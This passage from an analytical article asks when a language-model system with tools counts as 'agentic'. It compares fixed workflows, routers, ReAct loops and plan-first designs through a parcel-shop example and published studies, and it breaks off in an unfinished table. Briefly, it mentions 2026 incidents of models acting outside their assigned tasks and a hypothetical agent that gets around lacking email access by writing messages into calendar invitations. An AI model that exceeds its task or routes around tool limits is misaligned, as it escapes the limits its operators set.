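Mishra and colleagues place the policy within a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly while seeing only part of the situation. In RAG the hidden part is the knowledge in the documents, and in the parcel shop it would be the parcel's actual location. Each action is to search, reason, use another tool or stop. The system adds every result to a working memory, and the policy uses that memory to pick the next action.

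From this they derive four properties that an agentic RAG system must have: the policy runs in a feedback loop, the system writes its search queries as it goes, searching is one of the actions the policy can take, and the memory lasts for the whole task. They also require the policy to be stochastic (partly random). This seems unnecessary, since a model that always gave its most likely output would still choose tools based on what it had observed.

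The same framework makes clear why anyone would want the next call to depend on results. Mishra and colleagues write the aim of the system as

maximise E[ R − λ Σ C(a_t) ]

where R is the quality of the final answer, C(a_t) is the cost of each step in time and money, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose every tool call costs c. For order 4417, which had not left the warehouse, the fixed workflow spends 3c on tools. A policy that stops after the lookup spends c and can write an equally good reply.

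A fixed sequence is a policy that ignores the results, so the best possible policy always scores at least as well as the best fixed sequence. A particular model may still fall far short of the best policy. The loop also has to call the model after each result, which adds to C.

The mathematical definition of a policy, however, also covers the shop's rule "if there is no tracking number, skip carrier tracking", because the rule takes in a result and gives the next tool. In the notation, only the small θ, which stands for the model's parameters, distinguishes a model's choice from that rule.

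### Two separate questions

It helps to ask separately whether the order of calls depends on observations and who settles it:

| | The programmer settles the order | A model settles the order |
|---|---|---|
| **The order is the same whatever the system observes** | Fixed workflow: all three parcel tools run every time | A model drafts a sequence once, and code runs it for every customer |
| **The order depends on the request or on results** | Coded branches: a rule skips carrier tracking if there is no tracking number | ReAct loop: the model picks the next tool after each result |

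Systems in the top right cell are easy to build. The shop could show a model its three tools, ask for the best order and put the answer into code. *FlowScout* (2026) is a related but more sophisticated method that automatically searches for a good workflow using records of tasks that a system has already solved. It represents each workflow as a graph of model steps and tool calls, with links showing which depend on which. If the chosen graph has no branches, its order is fixed even though no programmer wrote it.

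The two cells of the top row look the same to a customer. Order 4417 triggers a pointless request to the carrier whether a person or a model came up with the sequence. So a system isn't agentic just because a model produced the sequence at some point. On the strict view, only the bottom right cell is agentic, while someone who thinks access to tools is enough would accept all four.

The cells describe pure cases, but some designs fall between them, such as routers and systems in which the model writes a plan for each request before any tool runs.

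### A test that changes one thing

The two questions suggest an experiment that anyone with access to a system can run:

1. Record a run up to some point, including the request and every result so far.
2. Change the request or one result, and hold everything else constant: the model, its instructions, the tools and the code.
3. See whether the system now calls a different tool, or stops where it would have made a call.
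4. If it does, find out whether the model's output caused the difference.

For the last step, the tester can repeat the changed run but replace the model's output with its output from the original run. The difference came through the model if the system goes back to the original call, and from code if it still makes the new one.

Order 5820, the late parcel, makes a good starting point. If all three designs work as intended, the results look like this:

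| What changes | Fixed workflow | Workflow with coded rules | ReAct loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about Saturday opening instead | Order lookup, as before | No call: a rule found no order number | No call: the model replied |
| The order lookup returns "packing" and no tracking number | Carrier tracking, as before | Policy search: a rule skipped the carrier | Policy search: the model skipped the carrier |
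| The carrier reports that a neighbour signed on Monday | Policy search, as before | Policy search, as before: no rule applies | Reply: the model saw no need to search |

In the middle row, the coded rules and the loop do exactly the same thing, so only the substitution in step 4 can distinguish them. In the bottom row, their behavior visibly differs.

Since a model's output varies, one pair of runs is weak evidence. A tester might run each version 20 times and compare how often the policy search follows. The change also has to be one that ought to affect the next call. Moving the parcel from one depot to another probably shouldn't, so the tester would learn nothing if the call stayed the same.

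The experiment can contradict the system diagram. Suppose the loop's instructions tell the model always to run the three tools in the usual order. A model that obeys still writes every call itself, with `tool_choice` left free, but no result changes which tool it calls next. On the strict view, this system is no more agentic than the fixed code. Du and colleagues make much the same criticism of methods that prompt a model to carry out a predefined workflow.

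The answer can also be mixed within one system. In the coded version, either ordinary code or the model might look for an order number in the customer's message. If the model reports that there is no number and a rule then skips the tools, the model's output caused the change, but the programmer still wrote both paths. Anthropic would call this routing and count it as a workflow.

FLARE is harder to classify. It starts a search when the model's confidence in what it is writing falls below a preset threshold. That confidence depends partly on the question, so the model contributes to the decision, but a fixed rule triggers the search. Mishra and colleagues call this "active" RAG and distinguish it from agentic RAG. They describe an agentic system as one that can discard a poor result and deliberately try a new query, whereas FLARE fills gaps during a single pass of writing.

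Another weakness is that the result depends on what counts as one tool. In Bouchard's example, the code always calls the database, but the model decides whether to query orders, refunds or stock. If the developer had offered a separate tool for each, the same decision would have counted as a choice of tool. A tester should therefore look more closely at general-purpose tools and treat very different arguments as different actions. Even then, Bouchard's design falls short in one respect, because the model can't send a second query after seeing the first result.

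### Coded branches also respond to observations

A critic can object that the strict view puts too much weight on observations. The two coded rules already make the workflow respond to observations, and a programmer could add more rules. If responding to observations is what makes a system agentic, a workflow with enough branches should be agentic too.

The simplest answer is that both questions in the two-by-two table matter. The dispute is about whether a language *model* is agentic, and the shop's rule about tracking numbers would work just as well without one. Du and colleagues' first criterion reflects this by excluding methods that leave the main decisions to outside rules.

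One reason the source of the decision matters, even when the calls are the same, is that a coded rule responds only to differences the programmer thought of. A workflow with ten yes-or-no conditions can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and no other difference between messages affects the order of calls. Carriers and customers write free text, so their messages can differ in countless other ways. For example, a neighbour may sign for the parcel, the driver may leave it in a shed, or customs may hold it for a missing form. The model in the loop can respond to any of these without a rule.

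This reply has limits. Once someone has listed the cases, a programmer can add a branch for each and reproduce the loop's calls exactly, so the two designs differ only on cases outside the list. The model may also respond badly to those cases, for example by sending a customer next door when the neighbour's signature was a mistake. That would be a reason to prefer the coded version, but it would not show that the model hadn't chosen.

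Classifiers are harder for defenders of the strict view to exclude. Adaptive-RAG uses a separate trained classifier to judge how complex a question is and picks a search strategy to match. The classifier can respond to wording that nobody anticipated, so the point about unforeseen cases does not rule it out. A defender of the strict view could still object that the classifier chooses among only a few preset strategies and that it isn't the model that answers. If a better classifier read every result and picked freely among all the tools, the whole system would choose from what it observed, and the defender could object only that the language model wasn't the part choosing.

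### The programmer chose the tools, and training shaped the choices

Another objection is that the model never really chooses, because other people made the important decisions earlier. The programmer picked the three tools, described them and set the step limit, and the model's developer shaped how it would use them. Anthropic acknowledges these influences in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which lists four parts of an agent (the model, the harness, the tools and the environment) and says that Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. Reinforcement might therefore seem to make the decision the trainer's, just as a coded rule would make it the programmer's.

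The part about tools is easier to answer, because choosing which tools are available is different from choosing among them. The test holds the tool set constant for this reason. With three tools and the option to reply, the model has four possible next steps after every result. The model may also use a tool in a way the programmer never considered. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic imagines an agent that can use a calendar but not email, and that finds it can pass on a message by editing a meeting invitation's description.

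Training is a closer parallel to code, since both are in place before the customer writes, but code is more specific. The shop's programmer can point to the line that skips carrier tracking, and anyone who reads it can predict the next call. Nobody who trained the model decided what should happen when a neighbour signs for order 5820. Training gave the model general tendencies, and the carrier's message then determined whether it searched again or replied.

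That contrast can shrink if a developer trains a model on so many identical sequences that it runs the same three tools whatever the carrier reports. Changing one result would then not change the next call. Such a model would not be choosing its tools, as the strict view implies, even though no code fixed the sequence.

The system around a model can also take away its choice of tools. After studying how people use its products, Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises in practice. Under the strict view, likewise, "agentic" can't describe a model on its own. The shop could use the same model in both of its parcel systems, and the model would be agentic only in the system that runs it in a loop.

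## The view that being agentic is a matter of degree

People who hold a third view would say that the shop's two parcel systems differ in how agentic they are. The model controls a little in the fixed workflow and a lot in the loop, and a developer can build almost anything in between. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for the smolagents software library, defines agents as programs in which a model's output controls the workflow, and calls agency a "continuous spectrum" because developers can give the model more or less power. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also describe a sliding scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, and they blame some of the recent confusion about agents on writers who ignore differences of degree.

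The best argument for this view is that a series of small changes can turn one parcel system into the other. The programmer could let the model skip carrier tracking, then let it skip the policy search, then let it run the two in either order, then let it repeat a call. Each change gives the model one more option. It would be odd to say that the system became agentic with the third change, when it behaves almost exactly as it did after the second.

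A defender of the strict view can answer that the first change is the one that matters, because before it no tool call depended on the model. That is a reasonable place to draw the line. But a model that may skip one call in three has little in common with one that works alone for hours, so calling both "agentic" tells a buyer very little.

### Designs between the fixed workflow and the loop

A router lets a model choose among several paths that the programmer has defined. In the shop, the model could label each message as a parcel question, a refund request or a general enquiry, and code would run the tools listed for that label. The label determines which tools run, if any, but the programmer decides the order within each path and where it ends.

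Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet (2026), in *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG*, built a router for document search. A classifier labels each question, and fixed rules send simple questions to a single search and complex ones to a longer procedure, which may first split the question into parts. If an evaluator rejects the answer, another rule allows up to two retries. Of the questions about a small collection of software-operations documents, 69.2% took the simplest path and about 5% took the path that splits the question. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several documents, roughly 16% were split. These shares stayed the same when the evaluator was switched on, so the path depended on the question, not on the search results. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, see this as a general weakness of routing, because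 the system chooses a path before it has any evidence and has no way to detect a wrong choice afterward.

A system can also keep the order of tools fixed and let the model write the arguments. Tang and colleagues describe HyDE, in which the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that text, because documents tend to look more like answers than like questions. The search always happens, but the model strongly influences what it finds. The parcel workflow is also of this kind if the model extracts the order number from the customer's message.

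Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, moved all the choices to the start. A planner model reads the request and writes the complete list of tool calls before any of them runs. It can't know the results yet, so it writes placeholders. For order 5820, the plan might be:

```
#E1 = OrderLookup["5820"]
#E2 = CarrierTracking[#E1]
#E3 = PolicySearch["late delivery, refund of postage"]
```

Code runs the calls and replaces `#E1` with what the lookup returned. A solver model then writes the reply from the plan and the results.

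Xu and colleagues wanted to save the tokens that a ReAct loop spends on resending the whole record at every step. Suppose that each request starts with *s* tokens of instructions, examples and question, and that each of *k* steps adds *m* tokens of reasoning, calls and results. The model then reads about

ks + mk(k − 1)/2

tokens in the loop, and at most about 2s + km in ReWOO, which needs only two requests. With s = 1,000, m = 200 and k = 5, that is 7,000 tokens against 3,000. When Xu and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-3.5 on six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens and scored higher on all six. They put the average gain at 4.4 points, but the scores in their results table differ by 2.6 points on average. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so the accuracy gain may not carry over, although the arithmetic about tokens still does.

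The planner writes the plan from the request, before any tool has run. It can therefore write a plan with no tools for the Saturday question, but for order 4417 the system still contacts the carrier without a tracking number. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) reports a more serious version of this problem in a rerun of ReWOO on tasks where the user had left out a necessary detail or the necessary tool was missing. ReWOO fails such tasks by construction unless the plan can include a step for asking the user or reporting that the task is impossible.

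Later plan-first systems write the plan as a graph. In *OrchDAG* (2025), each tool call lists the earlier calls whose output it needs. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a scheduler that checks the graph for loops before anything runs and starts each step only when its inputs are ready. In a worked example of a programming task, the scheduler ran ten steps in six rounds because several could run at the same time.

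The scheduler matters because a model can also write a plan that nothing enforces. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common design in which a planner passes its plan to an ordinary ReAct loop, where the model can depart from it. That model still makes all five decisions throughout, so a system isn't necessarily plan-first just because its log begins with a plan.

LLMCompiler, a method from 2024, enforces the plan until the calls have run, then a component called the joiner uses a model to decide whether to reply or plan again. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a more efficient version in which the planner rewrites only the part of the graph that a problem affects. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), FLOW refines the plan during execution, based on the progress of its subtasks.

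These systems react to results more slowly than a ReAct loop does. In the plan for order 5820, the policy search does not depend on the carrier's response, so a scheduler can start it immediately. If the carrier then reports that a neighbour signed for the parcel, it is too late to avoid the search, but the report can still change the next plan.

Finally, where `tool_choice` allows it, a developer can force the first call and leave the rest open. If the shop forces an order lookup, the model chooses only the order number in that first call and makes every decision after it. The model has to make the call even for the customer who asks about Saturday opening and has no order to look up.

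The table shows who makes each of the five decisions, assuming that code fills in the arguments on the router's paths:

| Design | Whether to call | Which tool | Arguments | Order | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Model, by picking a path | Model, by picking a path | Code | Code | Code |
| Fixed order, model-written arguments | Code | Code | Model | Code | Code |
| Plan executed unchanged | Model, before any result | Model, before any result | Model, with placeholders | Model, before any result | Model, before any result |
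| Plan revised after results | Model, at checkpoints | Model, at checkpoints | Model, at checkpoints | Model, at checkpoints | Model, at checkpoints |
| Forced first call, then free | Model, after the first call | Model, after the first call | Model | Model, after the first call | Model, after the first call |

### What the graded scales measure

Engineers were grading levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale to grow out of it is the car industry's set of levels for self-driving vehicles. The scales for language models differ mainly in what they grade.

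Hugging Face grades the model's influence on the program, with zero to three stars. Mitchell and colleagues adapted their five levels from work by Roucher and colleagues that uses the same categories, and they added a column on who is in control:

| What the model's output does | Hugging Face | Mitchell and colleagues: who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect on program flow ("simple processor") | 0 stars | Humans control everything |
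| Picks a path ("router") | 1 star | Humans: how functions run. System: when |
| Picks a function and its arguments ("tool call") | 2 stars | Humans: what functions run. System: how |
| Decides whether to continue ("multi-step agent") | 2 stars | Humans: which functions exist. System: which, when and how |
| Writes and runs new code | 3 stars | System controls everything |

Mitchell and colleagues use their levels to argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that nobody should build systems at the top level.

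Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead grade autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work while the agent helps on request. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5, whose only control is an emergency off-switch. To show that the level is a design decision, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2 the user edits the agent's plan and keeps some of the tasks. At level 4 the user only supplies passwords and approves things like the format of the final report.

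Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy. Hugging Face's "agency" differs from both, since giving a fixed workflow more tools would not raise its star rating.

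Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the single scale with four, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity depends on how far the system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality on the range of tasks it can do. In their ratings, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on each of the first three scales but only 2 for generality, because it can only drive.

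Tang and colleagues write that the extent of agentic behaviour in retrieval "depends on how much control the model has", which can range from single retrieval decisions to the whole course of a search. On this account, Self-RAG is an early step, and systems that let the model redirect the search after each result are more agentic.

Yet Tang and colleagues also draw a line between agentic workflows and the rest. They order workflows by freedom into linear, branching, iterative, recursive and agentic ones, and say that the designer fixes the control flow in the first four. Whether retrieval is agentic depends on who decides, however many rounds, components or tools the system has. So they treat "agentic" as a matter of degree only among systems in which the model has some control. Their own chapters make the line look less firm. One method they discuss asks the model whether it already knows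 the answer, and searches only if it doesn't. They put this method under routing rather than agentic retrieval, although deciding whether to search is the first decision on their list for an agentic model.

### Four designs on two scales

Suppose that an employee of the shop starts each run, which makes the employee the user in Feng and colleagues' sense, and that the shop gives the employee a different part in each of four systems. Applying the two sets of definitions gives these scores:

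| System | What the employee does | Hugging Face: model's influence | Feng and colleagues: user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, model-written arguments | Watches | 0 stars | Level 5 |
| Router | Approves each refund | 1 star | Level 4 |
| Plan executed unchanged | Comments on the plan, and the model rewrites it before it runs | 2 stars | Level 3 |
| Plan revised after results | Edits the plan and takes over some steps | 2 stars | Level 2 |

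On Hugging Face's scale, the fixed tool sequence ranks last and the system that replans ties for first, but on the scale of user roles, the fixed sequence ranks first and the system that replans ranks last.

These roles were chosen to make the rankings differ, and a shop could choose others. If the employee only watched in all four systems, all four would be at level 5. The scale measures the employee's role, which the designs in the first column don't determine.

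Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation that first runs the system with no help from a user. If the system reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5; otherwise the evaluator increases user involvement until it succeeds. A fixed workflow that handles routine parcel questions well would therefore get level 5, while a ReAct loop that needed an employee's approval to reach the same rate would get level 4. This result fits their definition of autonomy as how far the system works without its user, but it fits their description of level 5 less well, since they expect a level 5 agent to plan over long periods and make all its own decisions.

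### One number or a profile

The main objection to any single scale is that it hides which decision the programmer handed over to the model. Hugging Face gives two stars to both a system that executes a plan unchanged and a ReAct loop, but only the loop can stop when order 4417 turns out to be in the warehouse. The other system would still contact the carrier and get an error, and a shop that chose by the stars wouldn't know this before buying.

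Mitchell and colleagues' levels have a similar problem with a system that calls tools in a fixed order but has the model write the arguments. The model has no impact on program flow because the order never changes, so the system belongs at the lowest level. But humans decide which functions run while the model influences how they run, which matches the control column for a tool call, two levels higher. The example code for that level has the model choose both the tool and the arguments, so the level combines two decisions that a developer can separate.

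Counting possible sequences doesn't solve the problem. With four tools and at most five calls, the fixed workflow allows one sequence, a router with three paths allows three, and a loop with a forced first call allows

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ = 341.

The free loop allows 1,365 tool sequences, and so does a plan executed unchanged, because the planner could write any of them. The count measures how many sequences the model could choose, but not whether it can respond to tool results.

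A defender of the degree view can reply by reporting a profile instead of a single number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales are one such profile, and they handle some cases well. Adding a refund tool to the fixed workflow would raise its efficacy but not its autonomy, which roughly fits the view of people who stress the effects of tools. But each scale is still a single number, and none records whether the model chose the tool, the arguments or the stopping point. The table of five decisions, with a note of what the model had seen when it made each one, is a more useful profile for the dispute about tool use.

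On such a profile, one system is more agentic than another if its model has at least as much control over every decision and more over at least one. The ReAct loop then ranks above all five intermediate designs. Some pairs can't be ranked, because each model controls something the other doesn't. The router's model can leave tools out but can't choose what to search for, and the reverse is true of HyDE's model. Similarly, a model whose plan is executed unchanged can skip every tool for the Saturday question, which a model in a loop with a forced first call can't do, but only the model in the loop can react to what the order lookup returns.

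This reply answers the objection but somewhat weakens the original view. If two systems can differ without either being more agentic, being agentic is not one quantity, and "how agentic is it?" may have no answer. Organisations also tend to turn profiles back into single numbers. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) combines four kinds of authority into five levels, and the TrustX framework uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help sort agents by risk. A risk department deciding which systems need extra checks can use a number more easily than a table. The number should measure the risk the department is concerned about, since a scale of user involvement doesn't show whether the model can choose to pay a refund.

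### Whether a predetermined sequence scores zero

If being agentic is a matter of degree, a fixed workflow should fall somewhere on the scale. It could be at zero, where the model has no control over tools, or just above zero. How much the degree view differs from the other two views depends on where the workflow falls.

Hugging Face gives no stars to a simple processor, a system in which the model's output doesn't affect program flow. Mitchell and colleagues put the same system on the lowest of their "Levels of AI Agent", which sounds like a low positive score, but it doesn't meet their own definition of an agent because it creates no plans to suit the context. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues define agents as adapting how they act to feedback from their actions, which would also exclude a simple processor.

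Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer some support for a low positive score. They reserve an autonomy score of 0 for systems that can act only as their principal (the person or system in charge) dictates, but they also refer to AI agents that "merely execute predefined workflows". They give ChatGPT-3.5, which has no tools, a 2, partly because it produces its own responses. The model in the parcel workflow also writes its own replies, so it could hardly score lower. But it would earn that score for its writing, so the score would be the same if the shop disconnected every tool.

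It seems right to score a model's control over tools as zero when code chooses the tools, their order, their arguments and when to stop. Adding more tools to such a sequence changes what the system can do but gives the model no more control. Once the model writes an argument, the score should be above zero, because what it writes can determine whether a refund is £3.95 or £500.

The degree view agrees with the strict view that a fully predetermined sequence isn't agentic, and disagrees with the view that access to tools is enough. The degree and strict views differ on the workflow in which the model fills in only the order number, which scores just above zero. This workflow is agentic if every positive score counts, but not if the threshold is set higher, perhaps where results start to affect the next call. The scale doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

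## The view that a fixed order should be the default

Many engineers who build these systems ask whether the steps of a task are known in advance, and don't much care where the threshold for "agentic" goes. If the steps are known, they want ordinary code to run them in order. They would let a model choose tools only where nobody can list the steps beforehand. They can accept Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents without thinking that being an agent makes a system better.

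Will Larson came to this view while building an agent for his colleagues at the company Imprint. He writes in *Building an internal agent* that he began the project sure that a model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity. He still thinks this is possible, but now finds some problems "vastly simpler, cheaper, and faster to solve with software".

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) make a more limited claim in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, which describes their system for assigning customs codes to goods. They don't object to planning by models in general, but customs codes run from chapter to heading to subheading, so the tariff sets the stages and the model doesn't need to discover them. The same is true of much of the parcel shop's work, where we already know that the order lookup has to come before carrier tracking.

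### Predictable cost

A programmer who fixes the order of the tools usually also fixes how many times the system calls the model. In a loop, that number depends on what the model does, and each step uses more input tokens than the one before. Based on the token counts from the earlier comparison with ReWOO, a three-step run uses 3,600 input tokens and a six-step run uses 9,000, two and a half times as many.

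The cost of a coding agent's loop can vary widely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares repeated runs on the same programming problem and finds that the most expensive run generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) cites the same research for differences of up to 30 times.

Clearer instructions may not make costs more predictable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that changing the wording of the task had no measurable effect on how much the cost varied between runs. That variation grew almost in proportion to the average cost, becoming about 2.1 times as large when the average doubled. The paper suggests that the only way to make the cost more predictable is to reduce it.

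Parcel enquiries are much shorter than programming tasks, so their cost would probably vary less in absolute terms. Predictable costs also aren't always low. For example, the fixed workflow made unnecessary calls for order 4417.

### Repeatable behaviour

Larson's colleagues posted links to pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) in a chat channel. People often forgot to mark merged requests, so he gave the job to a model. He prompted it to read the last ten messages, pick out those with exactly one link, check the status of each request, and add a "merged" symbol where appropriate.

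The model sometimes added the symbol to unmerged requests, and then nobody reviewed them. Even occasional mistakes meant that colleagues could no longer rely on the symbol.

Larson then changed the system so that either the model or a Python script could coordinate a task. The script can use the same tools and still call a model for a particular step. He reports that this has worked very well for complex workflows.

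Larson gives no error counts, and his case is better evidence for using code than for fixing the order. The prompt already listed the steps in order, so the model may have misread a status rather than chosen the wrong tool. The script could solve that problem by checking the status without a model. A fixed workflow that still used a model to interpret each status might have made the same mistake.

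### Testing one stage at a time

The customs system shows how a fixed order can help developers find errors. It uses the Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods, in which a four-digit heading divides into six-digit subheadings. Each product goes through six stages:

1. A model extracts the product's material, form, function and other features from its description.
2. A search finds about 40 possible headings.
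3. A model cuts these to about ten by reading the headings alone.
4. A model ranks them again with the tariff's legal notes in view, and keeps three.
5. The system works out the six-digit subheading.
6. The system returns its top three codes, with arguments for and against each and quotations from the rules.

One of the products is a self-adhesive plastic film that protects phone screens. A model that answers in a single step often classifies it under "other articles of plastics", 3926.90. In stage 4, the system loads the notes and applies the rule that a specific heading takes priority over a general one, so it chooses the heading for self-adhesive plastic film and ends with the code 3919.90.

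Zhang and colleagues tested the system on HSCodeComp, a benchmark of 632 products from an e-commerce site. Its first choice matched the benchmark's label for 75.0% of products at four digits and 64.2% at six. The benchmark's code was among its top three choices for 91.5% and 78.3% respectively. They then traced each of the 158 errors at four digits to the stage that caused it:

| What happened to the correct heading | Errors |
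|---|---|
| The search didn't find it (stage 2) | 35 |
| The first shortlist left it out (stage 3) | 3 |
| The second ranking left it out (stage 4) | 16 |
| The second ranking kept it but put another heading first (stage 4) | 102 |
| The final scoring put another heading first (stage 6) | 2 |

Stage 4 caused 118 of the 158 errors, so the developers should work on it first. The log of a ReAct loop would also contain every call, but the steps could differ between products, which would make a table like this harder to compile.

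A fixed order can't ensure that the model gets each stage right. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for their design with plastic filament for 3D printers, which the rules classify by its form and not by the plastic it contains. But their own system classified such a filament by its plastic.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain because some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. For example, the benchmark seems to list the screen protector under 3926.90, which would count the system's answer as an error. A customs expert, with help from another model, reviewed all 226 cases where the system and the label disagreed at six digits. The rules supported the system's answer in 96 cases and the label in 34. In 83 cases professionals could reasonably disagree, and the other 13 had faulty data.

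Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true accuracy at six digits is about 85.8% if the 96 and the 13 don't count as errors, but their own counts give (406 + 96 + 13)/632, or 81.5%. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the review could raise the score but not lower it. Because they didn't run a model that plans its own steps through the same tests, the results can't show whether the fixed order made the system more accurate.

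### A bounded set of actions

Before a system goes live, a programmer can inspect the one tool sequence that a fixed workflow allows, but the parcel loop with a refund tool allows more than a thousand. The extra sequences are a practical concern because AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which models acted outside their assigned tasks.

But a developer can limit what a system does without fixing the order. If every tool can only read data, the system can't pay a refund, whatever order the model calls the tools in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the 20 teams interviewed restricted their agents in this way. Others ran them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, or gave them the same access rights as the user.

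### What companies have deployed

Pan and colleagues' study is the best evidence here of what developers do in practice. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed teams whose systems already had real users, 14 of them in full production and six in pilots. They also received 306 valid responses to an online survey and based their main results on the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use.

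Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent migrated software code to new versions in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their system took before a person intervened, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five. Counts were higher when Pan and colleagues included research prototypes.

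These figures don't show that most deployed systems resemble the fixed parcel workflow. One of the structured workflows helps clinicians get approval from insurers. Its developers fixed the order of the stages, so it always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. But the model completes each stage on its own and may still choose tools within it.

The number of steps is an even weaker guide. The ReAct loop handled order 5820 with three tool calls, all chosen by the model, while some of the structured workflows have more than 20 subtasks.

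The teams chose structured workflows mainly for control and so that experts could check the work. Cost seems to have mattered less. Teams told Pan and colleagues that running a model cost far less than paying specialists such as doctors and senior engineers. Speed was usually not urgent either, since 66% of the survey respondents who answered the question could accept response times of minutes or longer. A shop that answers thousands of simple parcel enquiries a day might care more about cost and speed.

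Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. They warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each design is. The teams also used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are far behind current ones. Some teams may have limited their models because those models were unreliable, and might give newer ones more freedom.

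### Turning exploration into a workflow

Developers can fix the order of a task only if they know its steps. When they don't, they can let a model explore and then put the steps that keep recurring into code. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft Azure that does this for faults in a large computer network. It has three ways of handling an incident:

| Type | What happens during a run | Tokens per run |
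|---|---|---|
| Agent-orchestrated | The model investigates within set limits, and a person approves any change to the network | 10,000–50,000 |
| Hybrid | Code runs fixed steps, and the model interprets, classifies or summarises at some of them | 1,000–5,000 |
| Deterministic | Code does everything | 0 |

A new kind of incident always starts with the model. It can then move down the table in four stages:

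1. **Exploration.** The model investigates, and the system records the complete run.
2. **Extraction.** If the model solves the problem, software turns the record into a template. It lists the tool calls in order, identifies the conditions that led the model down one branch or another, works out which calls need the results of others, and replaces details such as device names with variables.
3. **Promotion to hybrid.** The template needs at least ten successful runs, at least 90% of them with the same sequence of actions, and no safety violations. It must also pass tests that the system generates from the successful runs, and no person may have recently overruled it. Rules then replace the judgments that the model always makes in the same way.
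4. **Promotion to code.** After at least 50 successful hybrid runs, code can replace the remaining model calls if the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent and a rule covers every variation seen so far. The workflow must pass its tests without the model, and a person reviews the code.

In the parcel shop, extraction would replace "5820" with a variable for the customer's order number. It would also record that the tracking number used in carrier tracking comes from the order lookup.

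When the Azure system launched, the model directed nearly every run. Eight months later, code alone handled about 45% of runs, hybrids about 30% and the model about 25%. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled. The figures are consistent with one another. A hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as one that the model directs, so the new mix should cost

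0.25 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.28

of the original amount per incident, a fall of 72%. Still, the results come from one organisation without a controlled comparison. Malik reports that mistaken repairs stayed below 5% overall, but doesn't give separate rates for the three types, so it's unclear whether the coded workflows were as accurate as the model.

Extraction is difficult because a record of what the model did doesn't show whether it had to do it that way. In the parcel loop, the policy search follows carrier tracking, but that order may not matter. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) applies a strict test for this: a call depends on an earlier one only if it uses a value that could only have come from that earlier call.

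In a test on 15,775 known dependencies, about 93% of the links proposed by a simple automated version of the rule were correct, and it found about 94% of the true ones. Assuming that each call depends on the previous one was correct only 58% of the time. But shared values were easy to spot in this data, so the rule might do worse on ordinary logs.

El Yadouni and Li's system can also decline to produce a workflow. In one set of records, a model had used a to-do list to change a music playlist, but the records didn't show whether it had added songs or removed them. The system reported the ambiguity instead of guessing.

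*FlowScout* works from a larger collection of past tasks. It first extracts the usual arrangement of tool calls using process mining, a method for finding common patterns in event logs. It then adds a model step at the start to interpret the request and another at the end to write the answer. Next it repeatedly edits this draft, for example by adding a step or a branch, and runs each version on past requests. It compares the results with the recorded tool calls and answers to guide the next edit. It tries at most 30 versions and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of past requests.

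The tests of FlowScout covered finance, sports, travel and weather. One of the two measures is tool correctness:

tool correctness = matching calls ÷ the larger of the two numbers of calls

Calls match if they have the same tool and arguments and come in the same order as in the reference record. A system that makes the three correct calls and one unnecessary call therefore scores 3/4. For the other measure, a language model grades the final answer from 0 to 1. The averages were:

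| System | Tool correctness | Answer score | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
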